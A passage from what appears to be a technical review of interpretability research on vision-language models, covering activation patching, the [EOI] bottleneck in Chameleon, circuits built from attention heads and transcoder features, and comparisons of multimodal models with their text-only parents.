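In the naming task, information reached the answer directly from the image tokens, although the natural-image result rests on only 61 pairs. In the relative-position task, it passed through the question tokens. When the task was to say where an object was in the picture, the route depended on the kind of image, perhaps because the model first has to find the object in a cluttered scene.

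The prompt also matters. When Salazar and colleagues listed the allowed answers in a naming question, patching the question positions began to change the answer. Rewording the question without listing answers did not have this effect. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types name two options, as in "wood or metal?", which may partly explain why they found so little direct flow. A circuit for naming a shape may therefore differ between an open question and a multiple-choice one, even in the same model.

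Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, examined pictures that contradict general knowledge, such as a blue banana. In nine models, they inserted vectors from a run on a yellow banana into a run on the blue one, using one layer and 100 pictures per model. Replacing the vectors at every position changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in 60–84% of cases. Replacing only the vectors at image positions kept 97–101% of that effect in the LLaVA models and Janus-Pro, 81% in InternVL2-8B, 70% in Qwen2-VL-7B, and all of it in the larger InternVL2-26B and Qwen2-VL-72B.

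Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that the smaller Qwen2-VL moves some visual information into the text positions. Yet replacing the text positions alone never switched its answer from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing both the image and text positions caused 82 such switches, and replacing only the image positions caused 57, so at least 25 answers switched only when both groups were replaced. In those cases, both groups probably held "blue", and either could keep the answer from switching.

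They also report that replacing only the last position switched the answer to the usual colour in at most 1% of cases, and they conclude that this method, standard for text-only models, fails in vision-language models. That conclusion is too general, because patching the last position can work if the layer is late enough. Che and colleagues patched each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in turn, using their dot pictures. Before layer 15 of 28, replacing the image positions changed the count. Between layers 15 and 22, the influence of the image positions fell sharply and that of the last prompt position rose, peaking at layer 23. The question positions had almost no influence, so counting in this model resembles the direct route.

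InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B behaved the same way, but LLaVA-1.5-7B did not. In LLaVA-1.5, the influence of the image positions also declined, but the last prompt position never took over, and the count seemed to go directly to the positions of the generated answer. Che and colleagues suspect that LLaVA-1.5's training left this circuit underdeveloped. The model counted the dots correctly in only 24% of pictures, against 76% for Qwen2.5-VL, so there was little correct behaviour to trace.

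Tokenization could also explain the difference. LLaVA-1.5's language model uses Llama's tokenizer, which usually splits a number after a space into a space token followed by the digits. If LLaVA-1.5 produced the space first, it would predict the number at the position of that space instead of at the last prompt position. Checking the first generated token would show whether the routes differ.

### When an ablation sets off a fallback

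For naming, Salazar and colleagues found through patching that the last position reads the object from the image, but blocking that route didn't lower accuracy. Their explanation is that the question positions also hold the object's identity, and the last position reads it from there when it can't read it from the image.

To test this, they gave the model a noise picture and inserted the question vectors from a run on the real picture. The model named the drawn shapes correctly every time and the objects in natural images 82% of the time. So the question positions did contain the information, even though the model's answer followed the image when the image and the question vectors conflicted.

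A knockout therefore tests whether a model can work without a route, while patching between two real pictures tests which route it uses when both are open. This difference explains some of the disagreement in earlier work. According to Salazar and colleagues, Neo and colleagues inferred a direct route and Zhang and colleagues inferred a route through the question, both from the effects of blocking a route.

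The fallback seems to work in the other direction too. On the relative-position task with drawn shapes, 98% of answers followed the question positions, but stopping the question from attending to the image lowered the score by only 10.5 points. Image information must have reached the answer some other way, either directly or through the special tokens that mark the image's boundaries and the speakers' turns. Salazar and colleagues never blocked or patched those tokens, so their results don't show whether an [EOI]-type position plays a part in Qwen3-VL.

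Individual components can also be redundant. In five models, Liu and colleagues divided the effect of restoring a whole group of components by the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. The ratio averaged 0.32, which they take as evidence that the components carry overlapping information. But components that work in sequence would also give a low ratio. If component A feeds component B and nothing else affects the answer, restoring either one recovers the full answer, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect even though neither component can replace the other. Telling these cases apart requires tracing the connections between components, which is part of building the circuit.

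### Whether Chameleon's bottleneck survives the objection

A fallback can make an important route look unimportant when it is removed, but it can't explain a large loss. Chameleon-7B loses 92% of its captioning score without [EOI], so any other routes it has did not make up for the missing one, although brief fine-tuning can teach it to use them. The objection therefore applies mainly to ablations that had little effect, such as blocking the image positions, which left Chameleon-7B's ImageNet figure unchanged. That result shows that the text doesn't need to read the image positions for this task, but leaves open whether it normally reads them as well.

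For animal names, the patching experiment largely answers that question. The image positions still held the first animal and the text could still attend to them, yet the answer named the animal patched into [EOI] in about 90% of cases. By Salazar and colleagues' standard, this is evidence of the route that Chameleon normally uses. The lack of any effect in LLaVA-OneVision is also more convincing because knockout and patching agree there.

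Emu3's result is weaker because a quarter of its answers did not follow [EOI], and either route seems able to carry much of the information needed for a caption. Serra and colleagues also used their own fine-tuned version of the model. For captions and general questions, the evidence in both models comes only from knockouts, whose effects may partly reflect damage to heads that rely on the blocked position.

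A good next experiment would be the reverse patch, which replaces the activations at the image positions after layer 10 with those from a second photograph and holds [EOI] at its original value in every later layer. If the text positions get image information only from [EOI], the answer should not change. Once Chameleon's accuracy on Che and colleagues' dot pictures is known, running the test on them would extend it from naming an animal to counting.

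## Building a circuit that starts from an image

Knockouts and patches on whole positions show where image information travels. A circuit must also specify which components move that information and how they connect. Where the circuit starts depends on the model's design.

### Where the circuit begins

Most circuit studies of adapter-based models cover only the language model, so their circuits begin at the projected image vectors, after the encoder has done much of the perception. Gemma-3-4B, for example, takes an 896 × 896 image, which its SigLIP encoder turns into 4,096 patch vectors. The model pools these into 256 vectors, one for each square of 56 × 56 pixels. A circuit that starts from those 256 vectors can show how the model gets from a vector representing a dog to the word "dog", but not how the encoder produced that vector from the image.

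In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B a picture of a hand with six fingers, and the model answered five. Their circuit ran from the image vectors, through features for hands and for the number five, to the answer, and they found no feature for six. They suspect that the encoder didn't pass on the sixth finger clearly enough, but the language model could also have ignored evidence that was there. A probe trained to count fingers from the image vectors would help decide between these explanations by showing whether the count was available when the circuit began.

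Starting the circuit after the image encoder keeps it short and lets researchers reuse methods developed for text-only language models, with the image vectors taking the place of the first word embeddings.

In an early-fusion model, the tokenizer encodes little more than local appearance, and the model computes everything from the image codes to the answer in one residual stream. A single circuit could therefore include both recognizing the dog and naming it, but it would be longer and span more positions. Components at image positions also help to predict the next image code, so a component can be very active there without contributing to the answer.

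Because Chameleon has a bottleneck at [EOI], a researcher could first trace the path from [EOI] to the answer, then treat the important features at [EOI] as the outputs of a second circuit that starts from the image codes. This should work for naming animals in Chameleon-7B, but it would miss part of the computation in Emu3, which has another substantial route besides the one through [EOI].

### The same task in pictures and in text

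A component circuit consists of parts of the original network, such as attention heads and MLP neurons. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models use the same components for the image and text versions of a task. They built both versions of each of five tasks: counting objects, doing arithmetic with two numbers, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. For counting, the model received either a list of objects or a picture of them.

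The experiments used Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. All three have a separate vision encoder, so none is early-fusion in the narrow sense, although Gemma 3's language model trained on images from the start.

Each component was one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position. Patching them one at a time would take too many runs, so the team used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together from gradients. For a prompt $p$ and a second prompt $p'$ with a different answer, the estimated effect of component $u$ is

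$$E(u) = \left| (a_{u,p'} - a_{u,p}) \cdot \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{\partial \, \text{LD}_i}{\partial a_{u,p}} \right|$$

Here $a_{u,p}$ and $a_{u,p'}$ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and LD is the difference between the two answers' scores. The five gradients come from evenly spaced inputs on the line from the second prompt's embeddings to the first's, ending at the first prompt. Averaging them makes the estimate less dependent on the slope at a single point.

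The team ranked the components by $E$ and kept the top few percent. They then replaced the activations of all other components with their values from the second prompt and measured the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

$\text{LD}_{\text{full}}$ comes from the intact model and $\text{LD}_{\text{none}}$ from one with every component replaced. They kept the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 0.8, measured on a quarter of the prompts that they did not use for ranking.

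According to the sizes in the appendix, the visual circuits contain about 13% of a model's components on average and the text circuits about 5%, although the main text gives 15% and 7%. The team attributes the larger size of the visual circuits to images taking up more positions than text, since each position needs its own components.

Nikankin and colleagues compared two circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. They rescaled the result so that 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical circuits. For the picture and its text equivalent, they compared only each component's layer and number, because an image patch has no matching word.

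| Positions | Average overlap | Result of swapping in the other version's components |
|---|---|---|
| Data (the picture or its text equivalent) | near 0 | faithfulness no better than with random components |
| Query (the question) | 12% | little loss |
| Generation (the last position) | 38% | little loss |

If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 12% means they share about a fifth of their components, and 38% means just over half. If one circuit is larger, the overlap stays below 100% even when it contains all of the smaller one. The rescaling doesn't correct for this, so the low figure for the question may understate how much the circuits share.

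At the question and the last position, the text and visual versions mostly use different components, but the swap test shows that those components can substitute for one another. The components that process a picture cannot substitute for the ones that process its text equivalent. The image-specific part of a visual circuit is therefore near its beginning, where work on text is least useful to a researcher. Gemma-3-12B shows the same separation, so training on images and text from the start doesn't by itself produce one shared circuit. It remains unknown whether this also holds in models that turn images into codes.

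### Back-patching

In most of these comparisons, the models did better on text than on pictures. Gemma-3-12B named the right colour for 76% of the text prompts but only 46% of the pictures. Nikankin and colleagues found that image vectors became similar to the matching text vectors only in later layers, after much of the image information had already moved to later positions.

To test whether this delay was reducing accuracy, they ran each visual prompt twice. In the first run they recorded the image vectors from one, three or five neighbouring layers, and in the second they inserted these vectors at earlier layers. This back-patching raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap with text prompts.

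The average depends heavily on one result, a gain of 17.8 points for Pixtral on judging the mood of a scene. Without it, the average would be about 3.7 points. The team also tried many combinations of layers for each model and task and reported the best one. They don't describe using a separate set of prompts to choose it, so some of the gain could be luck.

To control for the extra computation, they also back-patched the text prompts. The gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. But two of the models already answered 99% of the text arithmetic questions correctly, so extra computation could hardly help there. A better control would insert later-layer vectors from an unrelated image, or use text tasks as hard for the model as the visual ones.

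### A feature circuit in Gemma 3

A component circuit can identify a neuron that matters without showing what it represents, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Feature circuits use more readable units. Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder, a sparse substitute for one MLP layer, for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B. If $x$ is the MLP's input, the transcoder computes

$$z = \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} x + b_{\text{enc}})), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

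Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and TopK keeps the 48 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each transcoder has 163,840 features, 64 times the dimension of the residual stream, and about one in 3,400 is active at any position. A transcoder approximates the MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer does, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vector it receives.

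Yang and colleagues trained on 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned ImageNet pictures and 72,000 questions about images, which took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs. They then built an attribution graph, which records how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output on a single prompt. The edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

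$$c_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top} \, J \, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

The vector $f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$ is what the source feature writes to the residual stream, and $f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$ is the direction that activates the target feature. The matrix $J$ describes how the layers between the two features transform the source's output before it reaches the target. If a "planet" feature has an activation of 3 and its virtual weight to a "Mars" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the "Mars" feature's input. To make these contributions add up exactly, Yang and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt.

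A transcoder only approximates its MLP, and the graph represents the difference by an error node:

$$e(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$$

If much of the path to an answer runs through error nodes, the features explain little of it. Yang and colleagues measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for always predicting the average. They reported the results only as curves, which were lower for transcoders trained on images and text than for those trained on text alone. However, they evaluated each kind on its own type of data, so the difference might reflect how easy the data were to reconstruct.

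*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) reports that transcoders for the same model, with 40,960 features per layer and 64 active, left 4.9% of the variance unexplained on average. Neither study reports results separately for image and text positions, so we cannot tell how well the transcoders reconstruct what happens at the image positions. Small errors can also build up over 34 layers.

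### Testing the Mars circuit

In the clearest example of a circuit, Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars followed by "This is the planet". The image vectors activated a general planet feature, which led to more specific features and then to one that responded to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. That last feature contributed most to the answer. Human experts found the circuit by grouping features with similar roles and adding up the edges between groups.

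To test the circuit, the team suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated those from a matching circuit for Earth. The later features and the output changed to Earth-related concepts. This is evidence that the visual features affect the answer, but the team judged the result by inspection, without a success rate or a comparison with random features. They also ran the test on a replacement model, in which transcoders stand in for the MLPs. Repeating it in the original Gemma would show whether the circuit is specific to the replacement model.

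Yang and colleagues report that features combining visual and verbal meaning appear only from around layer 20. But their arithmetic example includes features in lower layers that seem to represent numerals in general, so the layer where such combined features first appear probably depends on the concept.

### Finding the patches behind a word

Damianos and colleagues used transcoders to identify the parts of an image that lead to a particular word in a caption. They multiplied each feature's activation at an image position by the effect of its output direction on the word's score, then added these values over all features and layers to get a score for each patch. They then removed the highest-scoring patches and measured the change in the word's probability.

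The paper compares transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on the same model's MLP outputs. In its examples, the patches found with transcoders matched the word better, and removing them lowered the word's probability more. The two methods had almost the same reconstruction error, so reconstruction accuracy doesn't explain the difference. But the paper shows selected images instead of an average over a test set, so it is unclear how often transcoders do better.

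As a check, the team paired unrelated photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the highest-scoring patches barely changed the answer. This is weak evidence that the method chooses the right patches, because removing any patches should have no effect when the answer doesn't depend on the picture. The graphs are better evidence, since they showed few connections between the image and the answer.

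The study also used the shape of the graphs to predict hallucinations, meaning answers that the picture doesn't support. With 100 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, a simple classifier reached an AUC of only 0.68. The most influential measure was the distance in tokens between the ends of a path, which averaged 64 for hallucinations and 70 for correct answers. That distance could also depend on the length of the question or answer, so a classifier that uses length alone would be a useful comparison.

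Damianos and colleagues found that only four of the 40,960 features in a layer responded to exactly one text token, and concluded that the features don't each have a single meaning. Their criterion is too strict, because a good "dog" feature should respond to "dog", "puppy" and "terrier". A better test would be whether the tokens and patches that activate a feature share one meaning.

### Dictionaries trained on images and text

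In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, one for each of layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, using 1.5 billion image and text tokens. Human raters more often judged a feature to have the same meaning in images and text when it came from a later layer.

When the team replaced the image vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions, accuracy on questions about images fell only slightly. When they also replaced the text vectors, accuracy fell almost to chance, possibly because the dictionaries had learned mostly from captions. A dictionary can therefore preserve the image well and still be unusable for a circuit that continues through the question.

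The shared features in later layers may also have little effect on the answer. In the same study, setting all image vectors to zero after layer 12 hardly changed how coherent the model's descriptions were. This is consistent with the knockout results from other LLaVA models, but it doesn't establish that the image positions are no longer needed, because a coherent description can still be wrong. Any feature found at a late image position therefore needs its own causal test.

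Another study of LLaVA-NeXT, *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2025), used a dictionary for a single layer and had a multimodal model write the feature descriptions. Automatic descriptions could reduce the human labour in Yang and colleagues' method, but they need checking against new pictures.

A dictionary trained on both kinds of input can also split a concept that the model treats as one. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied GLM-5.2) trained separate autoencoders on the image and text embeddings of CLIP and similar encoders. They found pairs of features for the same concept that pointed in different directions. The image and text features for baseball, for instance, had a cosine similarity of 0.58. A shared dictionary trained only for accurate reconstruction will tend to give such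 a concept two features, one for each kind of input.

*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) addresses this problem by training the dictionary to describe matching images and text with similar features. Lee, Kwon and their co-authors argue that forcing two directions into one feature harms reconstruction, so they train two dictionaries and match the features afterward. Both studies used encoder embeddings, so their results may not carry over to a language model's residual stream. If they do, some of the separate visual and verbal pathways that Yang and colleagues describe in Gemma could come from how transcoders divide concepts. The problem would probably be worse in Chameleon, whose image and text vectors are nearly at right angles.

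### What frozen attention leaves out

Consider a feature at [EOI] that affects a feature at a text position through a single attention head. Ignoring normalisation, its virtual weight is

$$w_{s \to t} = A_{ij} \, f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top} \, W_{OV} \, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention from text position $i$ to [EOI] at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's transformation of what it reads. The graph treats $A_{ij}$ as a constant. In the model, it depends on the vectors at both positions, and a feature that raises it from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the contribution. That feature may have no edge to the target in the graph, even though the answer depends on it.

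An attribution graph for Chameleon could therefore show that "cheetah" information passes through [EOI], but not why the text tokens attend there, or why they attend even more to the last image position in later layers. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for building these graphs. It lists frozen attention as a limitation and attention attribution as a planned addition. Until such a method has been tested on images, researchers would need to combine the graph with knockouts and patches of the vectors that determine the attention weights.

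### From 256 to 1,024 image positions

The number of features that could appear in a graph is the number of positions times the number of layers times the number of active features. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) notes that Chameleon uses 1,024 positions for every image, whatever its original resolution. A smaller picture therefore wouldn't reduce the count. The table uses Yang and colleagues' setting of 48 active features for both models.

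| | Gemma-3-4B | Chameleon-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image positions | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 34 | 32 |
| Possible feature nodes at image positions | 417,792 | 1,572,864 |
| Error nodes at image positions | 8,704 | 32,768 |
| Possible edges between those feature nodes | about 85 billion | about 600 billion |

The number of possible feature nodes grows almost fourfold, but the number of possible edges grows sevenfold because each edge joins two positions. Gemma's image positions can attend to one another in both directions. If they could attend only backwards, as Chameleon's do, the increase in edges would be larger.

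A graph of this size would be impractical to inspect. Yang and colleagues kept at most 7,500 feature nodes, and their final graphs usually had fewer than 2,000. Computing one graph took 20 minutes on an H100 GPU, but collecting the examples needed to interpret about 1,000 features took 20 hours. The same limit of 7,500 would keep at most 1.8% of the possible image nodes in Gemma and 0.5% in Chameleon. Pruning this heavily could distort the circuit if Chameleon recognises an animal from many weak clues spread across patches, because pruning removes weak contributions first.

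Tracing only from [EOI] onwards avoids most of this growth. One position in Chameleon-7B has 1,536 possible feature nodes, fewer than Yang and colleagues' limit. Tracing the first half of the circuit, from the image codes to [EOI], would still involve the full number of possible nodes.

### Extending the method to Chameleon

Sparse autoencoders already exist for an early-fusion model. *SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to interpret multimodal models and to select their training data. Its model card lists autoencoders for Chameleon and its descendant Anole, as well as for LLaVA-NeXT. These autoencoders can help identify features within a layer, but they don't model the steps between layers that an attribution graph needs.

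As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a transcoder or attribution graph for Chameleon, Emu3 or a similar model. A survey from that month, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), cites Yang and colleagues for multimodal circuit tracing in Gemma, which has a separate image encoder. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders and attribution graphs to FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generate images by diffusion rather than by predicting image codes.

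A component circuit would be the least demanding first step. Nikankin and colleagues' method needs gradients only from the embeddings onwards, so the tokenizer's non-differentiable choice of codes is not an obstacle. However, four of the method's five inputs would lie between valid code embeddings, where Chameleon may behave unusually. Patching the highest-ranked components directly, with codes from two real pictures, would show whether the method's estimates are accurate.

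Training transcoders would require more care with the data for Chameleon than for Gemma. For a picture with a 20-token caption, about 98% of the positions are image positions and 0.1% are [EOI]. A transcoder trained on all positions equally could reconstruct image positions well and [EOI] badly, even though [EOI] matters most for naming the animal. Researchers should therefore sample [EOI] and text positions more often and report the reconstruction error for each type of position.

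Yang and colleagues found many near-duplicate visual features and suggest using cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can write to several later layers. Draye and colleagues trained such a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, a text-only model, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The activations for its 300 million training tokens took up about 20 terabytes before compression and 4 after. Chameleon-7B has twice as many layers and vectors twice as long, so the same number of tokens would need about 80 terabytes, or 16 after similar compression. Those 300 million tokens would cover fewer than 300,000 pictures with short captions. Computing the activations during training avoids storing them but requires recomputing them whenever the data are reused.

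*Apertus 1.5* describes another model with no vision encoder in its forward pass, so a graph could begin at the image codes, as in Chameleon. But these codes may carry more meaning than Chameleon's, so a researcher would have to test how much recognition already happens in the tokenizer.

For either model, the most useful first test would be the animal-name task, where patching [EOI] in Chameleon-7B changes the answer in about 90% of cases. The test would replace only the proposed circuit's [EOI] features in the original model, then separately replace an equal number of other active features as a control. If the first replacement changes the answer almost as often as patching the whole position and the control does not, the circuit's [EOI] features account for most of that position's effect on the answer.

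## Comparing a multimodal model with its text-only parent

When a vision-language model names Mars from a photograph, it may use a circuit that the language model mostly learned from text, so that training on images only had to connect the image vectors to it. Training on images may also have built the circuit itself. Researchers can often find out which happened in an adapter-based model by running its text-only parent. They can't do this for the early-fusion models Chameleon and Emu3, which have no text-only parent.

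### When the language model never changed

The comparison is simplest when the language model stayed frozen, as GLM-5.2 did when Lee and colleagues trained a projector for it. Every attention head and MLP that processes an image in this model was therefore trained on text. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, the model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, a gain of 14.5 points that required no new components in the language model.

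Components inherited from the text-only parent can still do something new, because image vectors differ from word embeddings and may activate combinations of heads and neurons that no text would. The encoder also does part of the computation. When Lee and colleagues trained the projector further on 1,000 examples of finding the same point in two pictures, accuracy on a benchmark for that skill rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. For the benchmark, they joined the two pictures into a single image, so the frozen encoder may have compared them, and the projector may only have learned to pass on the result. The gain therefore doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could already compare two sets of image vectors.

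### Comparing dictionaries

Most developers of adapter-based models also fine-tune the language model. Model diffing compares the fine-tuned version with the original, which can show what changed. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to three adapter-based models: LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B.

They took existing sparse autoencoders for the parents and continued training them on the multimodal models' activations for 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Each feature keeps its number, so its output direction $v_f$ can be compared before and after:

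$$c_f = \cos(v_f^{\text{parent}}, v_f^{\text{multimodal}})$$

A low value means that the feature has turned to a new direction. Batra and colleagues trained one version of each dictionary on all positions, one on image positions and one on text positions. The text version had the lowest reconstruction error and stayed closest to the parent's dictionary, while the other two turned more in the early layers. This fits the earlier finding that Gemma's early-layer dictionaries reconstruct image vectors poorly. Batra and colleagues used only the text version afterwards, so their results describe how training changed the processing of the question but provide little information about the image positions, where a circuit would start.

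From each dictionary they kept the features that had turned most (the lowest quarter of $c_f$) and were active when the model had an image. They then looked for features that respond more to a particular kind of question, and tested each one by removing its direction from the text positions in every layer. For the strongest spatial features, accuracy on questions about spatial relations fell by 10 to 15 points on average, while accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1.5. When they skipped the filter for turned features, general accuracy fell by 24 to 26 points, so the filter seems to find directions with a specific effect.

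It is less clear that training on images created these features. The cutoff counts a quarter of all features as turned even if hardly any moved. Training a dictionary on new material can also turn its features when the model is unchanged. A frozen language model would be a good control, because any turning there must come from the new material. The model that joined CLIP to a frozen Gemma 2 would suit this test, since dictionaries already exist for every layer of Gemma 2.

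Batra and colleagues also removed ten spatial features from an earlier checkpoint of PaliGemma 2. The average loss was 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the final version, and they conclude that the model acquired most of these features during multimodal training. But the earlier checkpoint had already been trained on images and lacked only the last stage, instruction tuning. They had also chosen the ten features for their large effects in the final version, so the effects were likely to be smaller in any other checkpoint. Comparing the model with its text-only parent would require removing the same directions from Gemma 2 while it answers spatial questions in text.

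### Facts that the parent can recall

Comparison with the parent can also reveal abilities that the multimodal model fails to use on images. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) showed multimodal models pictures of things with Wikipedia articles, such as a glacier, and asked what each one was. If the model recognised it, they asked for a fact about it, for example which country it is in. They asked the parent the same factual question, with the name given in text. Each pair of models answered 1,000 questions, then answered them again with an instruction to reason first.

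| Accuracy (%) | Name in text | Picture | Name in text, reasoning first | Picture, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

Text-only models recall facts in two steps. Early MLPs at the positions of a name retrieve information about it, and later layers use that information at the last position. Venhoff and colleagues found both steps in every text-only parent they examined, but only the second in the three LLaVA models. They propose that LLaVA recognises the object in its middle layers, too late for the early MLPs to retrieve anything about it. Reasoning before answering would help because the model writes the name as text, which then passes through the early layers.

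To test this, they took the parent's early MLP outputs at the name and inserted them into LLaVA. They used 100 questions per model that only the parent had answered correctly. The patch corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at a random position. The comparison is somewhat biased towards their method because they chose the position where the patch most favoured the parent's answer, which was correct for every question in the set.

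The evidence for late recognition has a gap too. A linear probe could identify the object from every layer of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from the middle-to-late layers onwards in the LLaVA models. But the probe averaged over the question positions, and the early MLPs that matter would act at the image positions, where the object is represented. The image positions could hold the object's identity several layers before the question positions do. Probing them separately would show whether LLaVA recognises the object late or recognises it earlier and passes its identity to the question positions late.

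The scores in the table also reflect two changes at once, because in an adapter-based model a picture replaces the name and fine-tuned weights replace the parent's. If fine-tuning made LLaVA forget some facts, its score would drop even if it recognized every picture. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores eight points above its parent. Earlier recognition alone could not raise it above the parent's level, so the weights can matter. Asking the multimodal model the same questions with the name in text would separate the two effects.

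The source of the text scores affects the comparison between designs. Venhoff and colleagues tested eight adapter-based models, five that they call native and one that uses cross-attention. They list no parent for the native models, so those text scores presumably come from the same weights as the picture scores. The native models' losses of 0 to 4 points would then exclude any forgetting, while LLaVA's losses of 11 to 18 may include it. The native models included Gemma 3 and GPT-4o but not Chameleon or Emu3, so the study doesn't show whether an early-fusion model in the narrow sense recalls facts as well from pictures as from text.

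### One small network before and after images

Training on images can also change how a model handles plain text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained their own 12-layer transformer, so they had the same network at each stage of training. It had to match a colour to a shape, then the shape to an item. For example, given "red circle, green triangle" and a list assigning an item to each shape, it had to name the item for red.

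After training on text with up to eight shapes, the model was perfect on lists of up to that length but averaged only 37.2% on longer ones. Buzeta and colleagues then trained it on pictures of the shapes, followed by a mixture of pictures and text, still with at most eight shapes. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%. Pictures take up many positions, so the gain might have come from practice with longer sequences. Spreading out the text with meaningless tokens raised the text-only model's accuracy to 57.5%, which accounts for only part of the gain.

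Another experiment patched activations between pairs of prompts in which an object's position in the list and its content led to different answers. The text-only model relied on position ("the second shape"), while the model trained on images relied on content ("the red one"). This is direct evidence that image training changed a mechanism used on text.

Pretrained models show a weaker version of the pattern. On a similar text task, Qwen3-VL models averaged 63.5% and their Qwen3 parents 48.2%, but in the older Qwen2 generation the vision-language models averaged 30.8% and their parents 30.6%. The models in each pair differ in much more than exposure to images. Venhoff and colleagues put Qwen2.5-VL's multimodal fine-tuning at over 4 trillion tokens, so the images may explain only part of any change.

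### A direction in place of a parent

Without a parent, one can look for traces of image training inside the finished model. The main attempt comes from Zhang and colleagues (not the group that blocked attention in LLaVA), who studied ten multimodal configurations. They averaged text vectors and image vectors separately and took the difference, scaled to length one:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}} \rVert}$$

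For Chameleon-7B, the averages came from the rows of the embedding table. Zhang and colleagues then gave the model prompts without any image and removed this direction from the residual stream after a chosen layer:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha (h^\top v) v$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component of $h$ along $v$. If the model then gets worse at spatial reasoning, the researchers conclude that its text-only reasoning uses something that image training introduced or strengthened.

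One task, navigation, describes a series of steps and turns and asks whether they lead back to the start. The control asks whether a logical expression made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not" is true. They summarise a result as the change on the control minus the change on the spatial task:

$$D = \Delta_{\text{control}} - \Delta_{\text{spatial}}$$

Removing the direction after layer 5 of Chameleon-7B lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6, so $D$ is 33.2. None of 101 random directions had as large an effect. In another run, removing the direction gave a $D$ of 15.2, while random directions scaled to remove equally long pieces of the vectors gave an average of −1.9.

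It is harder to say what it does there. Like Emu3-Chat, the intact model was already below chance on navigation, at 42.0%. After the removal it scored about 14%, so many answers must have been unusable or consistently wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy changes at such low baselines partly reflect a shift in which answers the model gives. The size of the effect also varies. In a separate session, the same removal at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 13.2 points, less than half as much.

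The direction also does not seem to store the route itself. At layer 5, a probe on the whole vector predicted whether a route ended ahead of or behind its start with 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. But the removed direction was itself a weak source of that information.

### Whether image training introduced the mechanism

Zhang and colleagues next removed the directions from text-only models. They infer that multimodal training introduced the mechanism if a direction matters in the multimodal model but not in the text-only one. The Chameleon row for the original model and the LLaMA test both use layers 0 to 7.

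| Direction taken from | Removed from | Relation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-7B | same model | navigation −27.2, $D$ = 32.0 |
| Chameleon-7B | LLaMA-7B | separate training | navigation −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | parent | $D$ = 18.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | parent | $D$ ≈ 34, with about 5 points lost on every task |
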